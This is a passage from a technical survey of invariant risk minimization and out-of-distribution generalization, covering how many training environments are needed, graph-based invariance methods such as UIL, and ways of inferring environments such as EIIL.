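|---|---|
| **−1** | **1** |

Its eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the eigenvector for 0 is (1, 1), which is the sum that survives. The environments never change a combination whose eigenvalue is zero, and barely change one whose eigenvalue is tiny.

When no eigenvalue is too small, Zhou and colleagues find that the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to 1/(Eγ²), where γ measures how far the environments shift the spurious features. Doubling the shift therefore reduces the examples needed per environment as much as quadrupling the number of environments. However, E environments have at most E − 1 independent differences, so in this model, if E is d_e or less, the smallest eigenvalue is zero no matter how much the environments differ.

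### Linear general position

Before Rosenfeld and colleagues, the main guarantee was a theorem in the original IRM paper. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that

Y = γ·Z₁ + ε, with ε independent of Z₁ and averaging zero
X = S(Z₁, Z₂)

where Z₁ holds the stable features and Z₂ the spurious ones, which may be correlated with Z₁ and ε in any way. The matrix S scrambles the two together, and some linear map must be able to recover Z₁ from the d-dimensional input X. Consider a linear representation of rank r, which keeps r independent directions of X and discards the other d − r. The theorem says that if it elicits an invariant predictor in the training environments, it does so in all environments, provided that the training environments lie in linear general position of degree r. This means that

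- there are more than d − r + d/r of them, and
- for every nonzero vector x, the vectors E^e[XXᵀ]x − E^e[Xε] from the different environments span more than d − r dimensions.

Here x is the difference between a candidate's coefficients and the right ones, and each vector in the second condition is proportional to the gradient of the squared error in that environment. If the classifier is optimal given the representation, the gradient must lie in the d − r discarded directions, since otherwise the classifier could improve. Gradients that span more than d − r dimensions can't all lie in those directions, so no wrong candidate can be optimal in every training environment.

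Arjovsky and colleagues prove that environments almost never violate the second condition by chance, but designed examples can. The regression problem at the start of this section violates it, because doubling the weight on X₁ produces a gradient in the same direction for every σ². Two environments were still enough in that problem, so general position is sufficient but not necessary.

The count can also be far too high. Suppose images have 10,000 pixels, which depend linearly on ten stable and ten spurious features. A representation that keeps the ten stable ones has rank 10, so the formula requires more than 9,990 + 1,000 = 10,990 environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold for their classification model is 11. They also object that the count depends on the solution's rank, but nothing in the IRM objective ensures that this rank is high. Arjovsky and colleagues call their own theorem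 pessimistic and report that two environments often suffice in practice.

### Getting by with fewer

The threshold of d_e + 1 applies to IRM, which may not use all the information in the data. In a version of the cow example where the two background scores have variance 1 in the first country and 2 in the second, cloudiness alone satisfies the IRM constraint, because a mean of 1 with variance 1 gives the same odds as a mean of 2 with variance 2. But among cows, any weighted sum that includes a background score varies more in the second country. A method that checks variances as well as odds can therefore rule out all such sums with two countries, however many background scores there are.

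Published methods make similar gains. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) use a variant of the same model. They prove that ERM and IRM both fail unless the number of environments grows in proportion to the number of spurious dimensions. Their own algorithm, which matches feature distributions across environments, needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious dimensions. For 1,000 dimensions, that means roughly ten environments instead of roughly 1,000, ignoring constants. A 2022 method by Wang and co-authors (not the team behind DivIL) uses second moments, such as variances, and needs only a constant number of environments, given unlimited data. Methods like these assume that the stable features have the same distribution among cows everywhere, so if one country had unusually small cows, the variance check could reject a useful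 shape score.

Limiting the candidate representations also reduces the number of environments needed. If a weighted sum is fixed in advance, the probability of an exact balance between two randomly chosen environments is zero. In the cow example, however, the learner can choose the weights after seeing the environments, so it can pick ones that produce an exact balance. It doesn't have this freedom with the coloured digits, which have only fifteen possible groupings. Kamath and colleagues prove more generally that two environments almost surely suffice if the distribution depends on the environment's parameters through an analytic function (roughly, one that a power series can describe). This result can't hold for a free choice of weighted sums, because it would then contradict the lower bound of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

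Selecting variables is also a choice among finitely many candidates, so a few environments can identify the right set. However, *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* shows that finding this set is NP-hard, even when two environments are diverse enough to rule out every set with a harmful spurious variable. The paper proposes checking only small sets and penalising each variable by how much the predictions vary when a set includes it, which works if the variables have a suitably simple structure. For weighted sums, Zhou and colleagues similarly construct problems with two environments in which exhaustive search finds the stable direction from a reasonable amount of data, but no fast algorithm can, assuming that a related search problem is hard.

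With a single environment, the invariance condition rules out nothing and IRM reduces to ERM. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) criticises invariance methods' "voracious appetite for environments" and proposes a method that needs only one. It trains a subnetwork to extract the spurious features, then matches training examples according to how that subnetwork classifies them. Instead of multiple environments, the method relies on the assumption that the subnetwork does extract the spurious features. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) lists three conditions, any one of which is enough for a classifier that is optimal in the training environments to generalise: the environments are sufficient and diverse, the representation function is invariant, or the training data include transformations that preserve the stable features. The third condition describes data augmentation, such as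 pasting cows onto new backgrounds.

### Most new environments instead of all

All the guarantees so far cover every possible new environment, which is hopeless for some families of environments. *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations* (Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai, 2022) gives an example that we can picture as a circuit. A power source that is always on feeds a lamp through 19 switches in series. In each environment, every switch is independently off with probability ½. If we predict the lamp's state from the source alone, the prediction "off" is right in every environment except the one where all 19 switches are on, which has a probability of 1 in 524,288. With 1,000 random training environments, the chance of including that one is about 0.2%, so the source looks like an invariant feature even though it isn't one.

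But someone who uses this rule in environments drawn in the same way will almost never be wrong. Parulekar and colleagues therefore ask for a weaker guarantee. They assume linear causal relations among n variables, an unchanged mechanism for the target, and training and test environments drawn independently from the same distribution. Then a number of training environments of the order of

(n⁴ + log(1/δ)) / δ′

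is enough, with probability 1 − δ, for the following to hold. In a new environment, with probability at least 1 − δ′, every feature selection that was approximately invariant in training still is. The theorem needs no general position, and it allows coincidences such as two causal effects that cancel.

The proof treats each environment as a single example and each representation as a classifier that labels environments "invariant" or "not invariant". Standard learning theory then gives the number of examples needed for a classifier that labels all of them "invariant" to do the same on new ones. The squared gradient is a weighted sum of about n⁴ products of the variables' covariances, which is where the n⁴ comes from.

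For ten variables and δ′ = 0.05, the formula gives about 200,000 environments, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. If the environments only fix the values of the same two variables, n⁴ becomes 2⁴ and the figure falls to about 320. The 2023 published version by Parulekar and colleagues extends the theorem to inputs that scramble the variables, but n⁴ becomes n⁸. The extended theorem also allows nonlinear spurious features, as long as some linear map of the input recovers the direct causes of the target.

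In the simulation, invariance often carried over to new environments even with far fewer training environments. With 3 to 20 training environments, most of the approximately invariant sets of variables remained approximately invariant in a large share of 100 new environments. The share was lower when the new environments came from a different distribution, one that randomly flipped the signs of the causal effects. These results concern invariance rather than accuracy, and a representation that discards everything also counts as invariant.

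Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, give a guarantee for most new environments without requiring invariance. They assume only that some classifier in the chosen class has an acceptable error in every environment, say below 26%, and they aim for an error of at most 30% in almost every new environment from the same distribution. Their algorithm picks the classifier with the lowest maximum error across the training environments. Pooled ERM can fail at this task because it minimises average error. Given one classifier with a 30% error everywhere and another with 0% in half of the environments and 50% in the rest, it picks the second, whose average error is 25%.

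The number of environments needed depends on what they call the domain shattering dimension. A set of environments is shattered if, for every way of dividing it in two, some classifier does well on one part and badly on the other. Take the second training environment and the test environment of the coloured digits, with four classifiers:

| Classifier | Error, training 2 | Error, test |
|---|---|---|
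| shape | 25% | 25% |
| colour | 10% | 90% |
| reversed colour | 90% | 10% |
| always 1 | 50% | 50% |

With thresholds of 26% and 30%, these cover every combination of good and bad, so the two environments are shattered and the dimension is 2. With dimension D and n training environments, the share of new environments where the algorithm's classifier exceeds the target error shrinks roughly as D/n. Dwork and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

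This result doesn't require linearity, so it applies to deep networks in principle. But the general upper limit on D grows with the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is, and the VC dimension of a large network can be in the millions. The theorem is useful for a network only if the environments are similar enough to keep D small.

The number of examples per environment also matters. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives an inverse linear relation between the number of examples each environment needs and the number of training environments, so doubling the environments cuts the examples needed in each by about half. The estimates of Zhou and colleagues have the same form.

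Which rule is better depends on whether the guarantee is for typical environments or for the worst one. In the regression problem, ERM is the better choice for new environments like the training ones, while the invariant rule protects against changes that the training environments may give no evidence of.

### When more environments do not help

Class labels carry less information than numerical targets, and this can make the number of environments irrelevant. Suppose there are two stable features, z₁ and z₂, and the label is 1 when z₁ is positive. In training, z₁ lies between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1, while z₂ lies between −1 and 1. The rule "z₁ + 0.5z₂ is positive" then gives the correct label on every training input, because 0.5z₂ is never large enough to change the sign. If a new environment contains the input z₁ = 0.5, z₂ = −2, the two rules give different labels, and no amount of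 data from the training ranges can show which is right. In a regression with Y = z₁, the same inputs would be enough to rule out z₁ + 0.5z₂, because its predictions would be off by 0.5z₂.

The impossibility theorem of Ahuja and colleagues for linear classification rests on cases like this. The label depends on which side of a flat boundary the stable features lie, and noise flips it with a constant probability q below ½. Suppose that the stable features are bounded in training and leave a gap around the boundary, but can take any values in new environments. Then for every deterministic algorithm there is an environment where its error exceeds q, the error of the true rule. The theorem concerns the worst case, and the error does not rise in a new environment whose data stay outside the disputed region.

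Suppose the stable features do have support overlap. If whole combinations of stable and spurious features overlap too, ERM and IRM both succeed, even when they use spurious features. If the spurious features can take new values, both fail, as in the earlier two-bit example with x₂ = 5.

For that case, Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck. Among the classifiers that satisfy the IRM constraint and have a low enough training error, they choose the one whose output has the least entropy. Suppose that x₂ agrees with x₁ 90% of the time in the two-bit example. Together, x₁ and x₂ have an entropy of 1.47 bits, while x₁ alone has 1 bit and still makes no errors. x₂ alone also has 1 bit, but it is wrong 10% of the time. If the classifier must make no errors, the method therefore chooses x₁.

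The bottleneck can't replace the invariance constraint. Suppose the label is 1 when two stable bits differ and 0 when they match, but is flipped 25% of the time, and a spurious bit differs from the label 10% of the time in training. The stable pair has 2 bits of entropy and the spurious bit has only 1, so the bottleneck alone would select the spurious bit, which also has the lower error. The invariance constraint rules out the spurious bit if its error rate varies between environments.

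The theorem for the combined method, IB-IRM, covers both kinds of data. When the stable features are fully informative, it assumes that they overlap and are cleanly separated, and that each spurious feature is a linear function of them plus bounded noise. Using a spurious feature would add that noise to the output and raise its entropy, so the method drops the feature. The theorem sets no minimum number of environments in this case, and the bottleneck works even without the invariance constraint (IB-ERM). For regression with partially informative features, the theorem still requires more than 2d environments in general position.

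In practice they minimise the variance of the output, which puts an upper limit on its entropy. The table shows error rates on two artificial classification problems.

| Stable features | Environments | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully informative | 3 | 42% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| fully informative | 6 | 37% | 46% | 2% | 43% |
| partially informative | 3 | 48% | 48% | 49% | 48% |
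| partially informative | 6 | 33% | 14% | 26% | 19% |

IRM gained from the extra environments only when the stable features were partially informative, as the theory predicts, although results in the last row varied widely between runs. The 43% in the second row is a problem for Ahuja and colleagues' recommendation to use IB-IRM when the kind of data is unknown. Their theorem describes the exact solution of the combined problem, and the practical version with two penalties doesn't always find it.

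### Nonlinear representations

Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that each environment would also remove one degree of freedom in the nonlinear case, but they could not state a suitable version of general position. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that the idea itself is wrong for nonlinear representations, and they support this with a construction:

1. Draw balls around the average spurious features of each class in every training environment, large enough to contain nearly all the examples.
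2. Inside the balls, use only the stable features.
3. Outside them, use all the features, as ERM would.

On the training data, this predictor is almost identical to the right one. With 1,000 spurious dimensions and balls with a radius 22% larger than an example's typical distance from the centre, the two differ on at most about 1 in 37 trillion training inputs, so the IRM penalty is practically zero. In a new environment whose averages are far from those of every training environment, nearly every input falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious correlations are also strongly reversed there, it can be wrong on more than 97% of inputs.

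Adding environments helps only by adding balls, until they cover the space of possible environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ERM could be expected to do just as well by then. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and that the IRM objective does not distinguish it from the right one in any realistic dataset. It does not show that gradient descent would find this predictor, and a network would have to learn a very particular switch between two rules to match it. For deep networks, a low training penalty therefore guarantees nothing about distant environments, however many training environments there are. Experiments are needed to find out how often IRM fails in this way.

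## Motifs and molecules: features that are stable only in training

A low penalty in training guarantees little for deep networks, so it may help to add a constraint that suits the kind of data. Such a constraint is possible for graphs because the part of a graph that decides its label often has a recognisable shape. Sui and colleagues based their second principle, structural invariance, on this.

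In a molecular graph, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. The usual classifier is a graph neural network (GNN), which repeatedly updates each node's vector using its neighbours' vectors, then combines the node vectors into one for the whole graph. *Unifying Invariance and Spuriousity for Graph Out-of-Distribution* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical mistake in the earlier task of recognising acids by their −COOH group (a carbon atom bonded to two oxygens, one of which carries a hydrogen). The model picks out the right group but also keeps a benzene ring, and then fails on test molecules that have no ring.

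### The smallest part that predicts the label

Let Y be 1 for acids and 0 for other molecules. Sui and colleagues define an estimated stable feature as a part Ĝ of the molecule G that satisfies E[Y | Ĝ] = E[Y | G] in training. It is minimal if removing anything from it breaks this equality. Anything in an estimated stable feature that is not part of the true stable features is stable-environmental.

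Suppose half of the training molecules are acids, and every acid has a −COOH group and no other molecule does. In every training environment, a benzene ring occurs in 90% of the acids and 10% of the other molecules. The group satisfies the equation, but the ring alone doesn't, because the average label is 0.9 for molecules with the ring and 0.1 for those without it, while the whole molecule gives 1 or 0. The group and the ring together also satisfy the equation, so the ring is a stable-environmental feature that an extractor may keep.

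Sufficiency and invariance both hold when the representation includes the ring, so neither is a reason to drop it, as with colour in the noise-free version of the coloured digits. But a classifier that relies partly on the ring may misclassify acids without one.

Even without label noise, the minimal set may differ from the true stable features. If the ring occurred in every acid and nowhere else, it would satisfy the equation alone, and there would be two minimal sets, one of them wrong. A minimal set can also be too small. The −COOH group contains an −OH group, which alcohols also have. If every training molecule with −OH is an acid, −OH alone predicts the label perfectly, and the minimal set leaves out the rest of −COOH.

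More environments can expose such a mistake. In one example in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), a single feature and a pair containing it both look invariant across two environments, but only the pair still looks invariant when a third is added.

### How the method splits a graph

The method is called Unified Invariant Learning (UIL). It first runs a GNN over the graph, and two small networks then give each node and each edge a score between 0 and 1. Multiplying the graph by these scores, the "masks", gives the estimated stable part. Multiplying it by one minus the scores gives the environmental part. Training minimises

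L = L_suf + α·L_str + β·L_sem

where α and β are weights and the terms stand for sufficiency, structural invariance and semantic invariance.

The sufficiency loss is the classifier's cross-entropy when it sees only the stable part, plus a term that should keep the masks close to a target share ρ of the graph. The model learns ρ as well, since nobody knows in advance how large the stable part is. For masks M with k elements, the extra term is

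(average of M − ρ) + (share of M above 0 − ρ)

This formula doesn't work as printed. It has no absolute value or square, so the loss keeps falling as the masks shrink and ρ grows. The scores also come from a sigmoid function, whose output is always above 0, so the second share is always 1. The program presumably uses a working version. This matters because a limit on size would be the most direct reason for an extractor to drop an unnecessary ring.

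For the semantic loss, UIL adds the stable vector of one graph to the environmental vector of each graph in the group in turn, and trains the classifier to predict the first graph's label from each sum. If the ring is in the environmental part, acids appear with or without rings at random, and the classifier learns to ignore the rings. But a ring in the stable part stays with its acid through every exchange, so the loss does not discourage the classifier from using it.

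The structural loss, which compares graphons, is meant to deal with that case. Azizpour, Ramezanpour and Segarra (2025) describe graphons in *From Moments to Models* as generative models for random graphs. A graphon is a symmetric function W that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a probability. In a graph drawn from W, each node has a random position between 0 and 1, and an edge joins the nodes at positions u and v with probability W(u, v).

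In practice, UIL estimates a square table of edge frequencies. It puts the nodes of each graph in order of their average edge score, lines the graphs up, and finds one table that fits all the graphs with the same label and environment. If the extractor kept exactly the −COOH group and always put the carbon first, the table for acids would have a 1 between the carbon and each oxygen and a 0 between the two oxygens. The structural invariance principle requires the graphons for a given label to be identical in every pair of environments. The loss is

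L_str = sum over labels y and pairs of environments e, e′ of ‖W_e^y − W_e′^y‖

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two tables. Sui and colleagues use it because the standard measure of difference between graphons, the cut distance, is hard to compute but never exceeds it. UIL has no environment labels, so it forms the environments itself by clustering the environmental vectors.

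### What the experiments found

Sui and colleagues ran seven tests, five of them on data that Gui, Li and colleagues (2022) prepared for their benchmark *GOOD*. In its Motif dataset, each graph consists of a base (a wheel, tree or ladder) attached to a small pattern (a house, cycle or crane), and the pattern alone determines the label. In the base test, houses are usually paired with wheels, cycles with trees and cranes with ladders. These pairings hold for 99% of the graphs in the first training environment, 97% in the second and 95% in the third, but base and pattern are unrelated in the test data. Gui and colleagues deliberately kept the training environments similar, because mixing very different correlations would have weakened the spurious one. The base is therefore very nearly a stable-environmental feature.

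The other datasets are CMNIST, a graph version of the coloured digits in which the test colour never occurs in training, and two sets of molecules. One set is labelled by whether a molecule inhibits HIV, the other by whether it passes from the blood into the brain (BBBP). The test molecules differ from those in training in size or in scaffold, the molecule's structural core. Scores are accuracies, except for molecules, where they are the percentage chance that a random positive molecule ranks above a random negative one. The first column of scores shows ERM's results on new graphs from the training environments, which Gui and colleagues measured.

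| Data and what changes | ERM, familiar environments | ERM | IRM | Best rival | UIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, base | 92.0 | 81.4 | 80.7 | 83.7 | 87.0 |
| Motif, size | 91.7 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 73.3 | 74.8 |
| CMNIST, colour | 78.0 | 28.6 | 27.8 | 33.2 | 35.7 |
| HIV, scaffold | 84.2 | 72.3 | 72.6 | 73.6 | 73.8 |
| HIV, size | 88.1 | 63.3 | 59.9 | 72.6 | 74.3 |
| BBBP, scaffold | – | 68.1 | 67.2 | 69.7 | 70.5 |
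| BBBP, size | – | 78.3 | 77.6 | 79.5 | 80.3 |

UIL averages 70.90, compared with 66.11 for ERM and 65.08 for IRM. Its mean is higher than those of the sixteen other methods in every row. GREA has the second-highest average, at 66.78.

UIL's gain varies a lot between tests. It recovers about half of the accuracy that ERM loses between familiar and new environments on Motif (base), and nearly as much on HIV (size), but only 12% to 19% on the other three tests that report a score for familiar environments. It leads the best rival on each test by at least two standard errors only on Motif (base) and HIV (size). Some of the lead may come from tuning. Sui and colleagues copied the ERM and IRM scores for the first five rows from Gui and colleagues, who tuned one or two settings per method over three to eight values. Tuning for UIL covered both loss weights, ρ, the number of environments, the batch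 size and the learning rate.

In a separate test, Sui and colleagues examined stable-environmental features directly by adding random edges to graphs of about 240 nodes, with a probability of 0.001 per pair of nodes in training and 0.003 in the test. If every pair can receive an edge, this adds roughly 28 edges per graph in training and 85 in the test. UIL identified the true stable part more precisely than the methods that rely mainly on semantic invariance, and it classified the test graphs more accurately.

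These random edges are a milder problem than the benzene ring. Sui and colleagues describe p as the same for every class, so the edges carry no information about the label in training or testing. A method that keeps them performs worse because its GNN receives three times as much noise as before, while the relations between features and the label stay the same.

Sui and colleagues also measured how far the extracted parts differ between the environments of the Motif data, averaged over classes and pairs of environments:

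| Part of the graph | Average graphon distance |
|---|---|
| whole graph | 12.37 |
| true environmental part | 11.50 |
| stable part according to DIR | 7.90 |
| stable part according to CAL | 7.78 |
| stable part according to UIL without the structural loss | 7.27 |
| stable part according to GREA | 6.05 |
| stable part according to UIL | 4.65 |
| true stable part | 2.20 |

(A cut distance between graphons can't exceed 1, so these figures must be on another scale, and only comparisons between them mean much.) The structural loss reduces the distance from 7.27 to 4.65, but it trains the extractor to do this, and an extractor that returned an empty graph would score 0. The distance for the true stable parts is more informative. It is much smaller than for the environmental parts, as the structural principle assumes, but it isn't 0 even though the patterns are the same in all environments, because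 estimation error alone produces a noticeable distance.

In the ablation, the full method did best. Semantic invariance alone and structural invariance alone each gave little improvement and sometimes did worse than ERM. The structural-only result is harder to interpret, because that version estimated graphons from whole graphs instead of extracted parts. It shows that matching whole graphs works poorly, as one would expect when the environments change most of the graph.

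### What excludes the random edges

Sui and colleagues object to relying on semantic invariance alone because one can check it only on the training environments. But their structural principle has the same limitation. Random edges that appear with the same probability p in every training environment give the same expected graphon in all of them. The extracted part therefore satisfies the structural principle whether or not it includes these edges, so something else has to remove them.

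Proposition 2 in the paper nevertheless states that minimising the full loss brings the extracted part as close as one likes to the minimal stable features. The proof is short. Let w be the probability of an edge at some position in the true stable part. Adding the random edges raises it to w + p(1 − w), since a random edge makes a difference only where there was no edge already. The appendix then models the estimate of this number in each environment as a normal variable:

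estimate ~ N(w + p(1 − w), εp)

For two environments, the means are equal and cancel, which leaves

difference ~ N(0, 2εp)

A smaller p gives a smaller difference, so the proof concludes that the structural loss pushes p to 0.

This result depends entirely on the variance. The appendix assumes, without deriving it, that estimation error grows in proportion to p. If the estimate were exact, the difference would be 0 for every p and the random edges would not affect the structural loss.

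The assumption is reasonable if the estimate is an average over m independent graphs. Its variance is then q(1 − q)/m, where q = w + p(1 − w). The table gives q(1 − q) for several values of w.

| Edge probability w in the true stable part | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Where the true stable part never has an edge, the variance is close to p/m for small p, as the proof requires. Where it sometimes has an edge, random edges can make the estimate steadier, and keeping them then lowers the loss. The proof relies on Sui and colleagues' expectation that the graphon of the true features has values near 0 or 1 and that the graphon of stable-environmental features is irregular.

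It also works only if the number of graphs is limited. A hundred times as many graphs per environment would cut the typical difference to a tenth, so the pressure against random edges weakens as the number of graphs grows. The pressure may still be strong enough in practice, because the running-time analysis implies that UIL estimates its graphons anew for each batch, and a batch of 128 graphs with three classes and three environments leaves about 14 graphs per table.

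Since only the noise matters, the penalty in the proof would be the same if the two environments were random halves of a single environment. On this reading, the structural loss removes random edges because they vary from graph to graph, and the comparison between environments contributes nothing. UIL's performance hardly depended on the number of environments it inferred, which fits this reading, although other explanations are possible. A simple test would be to run UIL with randomly assigned environments.

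A theorem of Azizpour and colleagues separates the two sources of difference explicitly. They compare how often some small pattern F, such as a triangle, occurs in two graphs of n nodes. If the graphons behind the graphs are at most ε apart in cut distance, then with high probability

difference in frequency ≤ e(F)·ε + sampling error

where e(F) is the number of edges in the pattern. Random edges with a common p add nothing to the first term. The second term can be very large for small graphs. For triangles in graphs of 25 nodes, about the size of the average HIV molecule, it comes to about 1.8 at 90% confidence, although two frequencies can't differ by more than 1. It takes about 3,000 nodes to bring it down to 0.1. UIL pools many graphs, which helps, but a single molecule tells us very little about a graphon.

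The noise argument doesn't apply to features with a regular shape. If the extractor aligns the rings correctly, a benzene ring in 90% of acids contributes a variance of 0.09/m at each of its bonds, so the loss still favours dropping it, but a ring in all acids contributes none. Once a feature occurs in more than half of a class, the loss penalises it less the more reliably it accompanies the label, which is the opposite of what we want.

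The bases in the Motif data are regular in this sense, since a wheel is as regular as a house. Wheels accompany 99% of the houses in one training environment and 95% in another, a real difference of 0.04 at each edge of the wheel. With 14 graphs per table, the standard deviation from sampling is about 0.06, which is larger than that difference. UIL's own clusters may differ more than these two environments do. For example, a cluster that collected the few houses on trees and ladders would make the base stand out. The good result on this dataset could therefore come from the clustering, the noise penalty or the semantic loss, and the published comparisons don't separate their effects.

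Zhou and colleagues study linear relations with normal noise. In their model, the spurious features equal μ·Y plus noise, where the vector μ may depend on the environment. They prove that if μ is the same in every environment, no amount of data identifies the stable features, because the environments are then statistically identical and comparing them doesn't help. The different conclusion in Proposition 2 is possible only because of an assumption about the shape of the features.

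Their experiments also show that a gain in accuracy isn't enough to infer a mechanism. On coloured digits whose colour error didn't vary between training environments, IRM scored 61% and ERM 54%, each on the group of images where it did worst. The environments differed only by chance, so differences between them can't explain IRM's lead. When the environments did vary, the figures rose to 84% for IRM and 76% for ERM.

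### When the true features differ between environments

The structural principle can also rule out the right features. It requires graphs with the same label to have the same average extracted structure in every environment. This is a graph version of the fairness criterion called separation, which a feature can fail even if it meets the invariance condition.

Carboxylic acids contain a −COOH group, while sulfonic acids have an −SO₃H group instead. Suppose that 90% of the acids in one laboratory's collection are carboxylic and 10% are sulfonic, while another laboratory's collection is split evenly. Both groups indicate an acid in both collections, so an extractor that keeps them satisfies sufficiency and invariance. But the edge frequencies for −COOH are 0.9 in one collection and 0.5 in the other. The structural loss penalises this difference, which more data won't remove. Only the sufficiency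 loss keeps the extractor from dropping one of the groups.

How serious this is depends on how uniform real classes are. *G-Mixup* (2022), which uses graphons to create extra training graphs, found clearly different graphons for different classes. In one collection of Reddit discussions, graphs in one class have a single node with very many connections, and graphs in the other have two. This is evidence that a class has a typical structure, but not that all its members share it. Azizpour and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume a single generative model per class. They cluster the graphs by how often small patterns occur in them and estimate one graphon per cluster. A structural loss that did the same within each class could compare carboxylic acids with other carboxylic acids.

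The evidence for the structural principle comes from artificial graphs. Besides using Motif, Sui and colleagues built a dataset in which each graph contains one to five copies of its class's pattern. The average distance between environments was 5.43 for the true stable parts and 13.10 for the environmental parts. Both datasets were designed so that every class has one kind of pattern, so they can't show whether acids or HIV inhibitors are equally uniform.

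Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025) build on a similar premise in *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*. They assume that environments tend to change the non-causal parts of a graph more than the causal part, and derive from this that the causal part shifts strictly less between environments than any other part. This strict inequality can't hold for stable-environmental features in the training data. If neither the −COOH group nor the ring changes in frequency, both have a shift of zero, and so does an empty graph.

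Their method doesn't use environments. They found that a GNN's output vectors get shorter as its inputs move away from the training data, for instance when they randomly rewired a growing share of the edges. They therefore train the extractor to choose parts with long vectors. This may well remove rare or irregular structures, but if a ring is common in the training data, the length of its vector doesn't indicate that rings will be rare later.

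### Putting the duplicate in the other part

One can also look for a reason unrelated to environments to drop the ring. Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta (2025), in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information*, note that learned graph representations often still contain spurious parts. They propose rewarding information about the label that the stable and environmental parts share.

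Mutual information doesn't isolate this shared information, so they use a finer decomposition. For two parts A and B, the unique information in A is the smallest value of I(Y; A | B) over all joint distributions that keep the relation of each part to the label as it is. The redundant information is the rest of what A says about the label:

Red(Y: A, B) = I(Y; A) − Uni(Y: A | B)

In the acid example, the group alone determines the label, so the ring has no unique information and all of the ring's 0.53 bits are redundant. The table compares three ways to divide the molecule.

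| Stable part | Environmental part | Information in the stable part | Redundant information |
|---|---|---|---|
| group and ring | neither | 1 bit | 0 |
| group | ring | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| ring | group | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |

Sufficiency alone doesn't distinguish between the first two rows. Adding a reward for redundancy favours the second row, which is the correct division, even if the ring has the same relation to the label in every training environment. This is a better reason to exclude this kind of stable environmental feature than the structural loss provides.

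It depends on the group being fully informative. Halder and colleagues point out that a spurious feature may carry more information than the stable one if it is an effect of the label, as colour is in the coloured digits. In the second training environment, colour carries 0.53 bits of information about the label and shape carries 0.19, all of it redundant with colour. The sum of the two quantities is 0.72 bits if the stable part contains only colour, 0.60 if it contains both features and 0.38 if it contains only shape, so maximising the plain sum would select colour. Halder and colleagues combine redundancy with further terms, which may change the choice.

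Redundancy doesn't help distinguish a feature from its perfect duplicate either. If every training acid has both the group and the ring and no other training molecule has either, the second and third rows of the table become identical, with 1 bit in each column. Only molecules with just the group or just the ring can then show which feature makes a molecule an acid.

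## Graphs without environment labels: guessing the environments

Few collections of graphs record which environment each graph came from. One can compute a molecule's scaffold, but someone still has to decide which scaffolds together make up an environment (Yao, Xi and colleagues, 2026, *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization*). For proteins and social networks, the graphs may be the only information available. Many methods therefore infer the environments, as UIL does by clustering, and then check the invariance condition across them.

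### Clustering, splitting and recombining

Clustering is the simplest approach. GIL (Li and colleagues, 2022) estimates the stable part of each graph and infers the environments by clustering what is left over. This works if the graphs in each cluster share their spurious features. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) clustered a trained network's vectors for DrugOOD, a benchmark of drug molecules with many recorded environments. The clusters matched those environments poorly.

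A second approach looks for the split that makes a trained model violate invariance as badly as possible. Creager and colleagues call their version EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning). With two environments, it works as follows:

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data, usually with ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give each example i a probability q_i of belonging to the first environment, starting from random values.
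3. Compute the reference model's IRMv1 derivative in each environment, weighting the examples by these probabilities. Adjust the q_i by gradient steps to make the sum of the two derivatives' sizes as large as possible.
4. Assign each example to an environment at random, using its q_i.
5. Train a new model from scratch with an invariance method on the two environments.

Step 3 has a simple solution if the reference model outputs the log-odds of one of two classes. Multiplying its outputs by a number slightly above 1 makes every prediction more confident, which lowers the loss on examples the model gets right and raises it on those it gets wrong. The two kinds of example therefore contribute to the derivative with opposite signs, and they offset each other when mixed in one environment. The sum is largest when one environment contains the examples the model gets right and the other contains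 those it gets wrong.

On the coloured digits, the ERM network mostly follows colour, so colour matches the label for nearly all the digits in the first guessed environment and almost none in the second. For a reference model that uses colour alone, the group sufficiency gap rises from 0.1 with the original environments to its maximum of 1 with the guessed ones. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in both guessed environments, because the colour errors are independent of the label flips. The guessed environments therefore separate shape from colour more sharply than the original ones do. Creager and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 68.4% with EIIL, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments and 13.8% for ERM.

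A split with a large gap isn't necessarily useful, however. Creager and colleagues note that putting all examples with label 1 in one environment and all those with label 0 in the other also gives a gap of 1. But then every feature, including shape, fails the invariance condition.

EIIL also depends on the reference model having learned the spurious feature. When Creager and colleagues flipped fewer than 10% of the labels, shape became the better cue in training and ERM learned it. EIIL then split the examples with flipped labels from the rest. Shape's relation to the label reversed between these two environments while colour's stayed the same, so an invariance method would favour colour. EIIL failed in these tests and ERM did well. With a hand-coded colour classifier as the reference, EIIL did well at every noise level. EIIL therefore replaces environment labels with the assumption that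 ordinary training learns the spurious feature.

The third approach makes new graphs. DIR and GREA cut each training graph into an estimated stable part and a remainder, attach the stable part of one graph to the remainder of another, and keep the first graph's label. If the cut is right, the remainders in the new graphs are unrelated to the labels, so the new graphs form an ideal extra environment.

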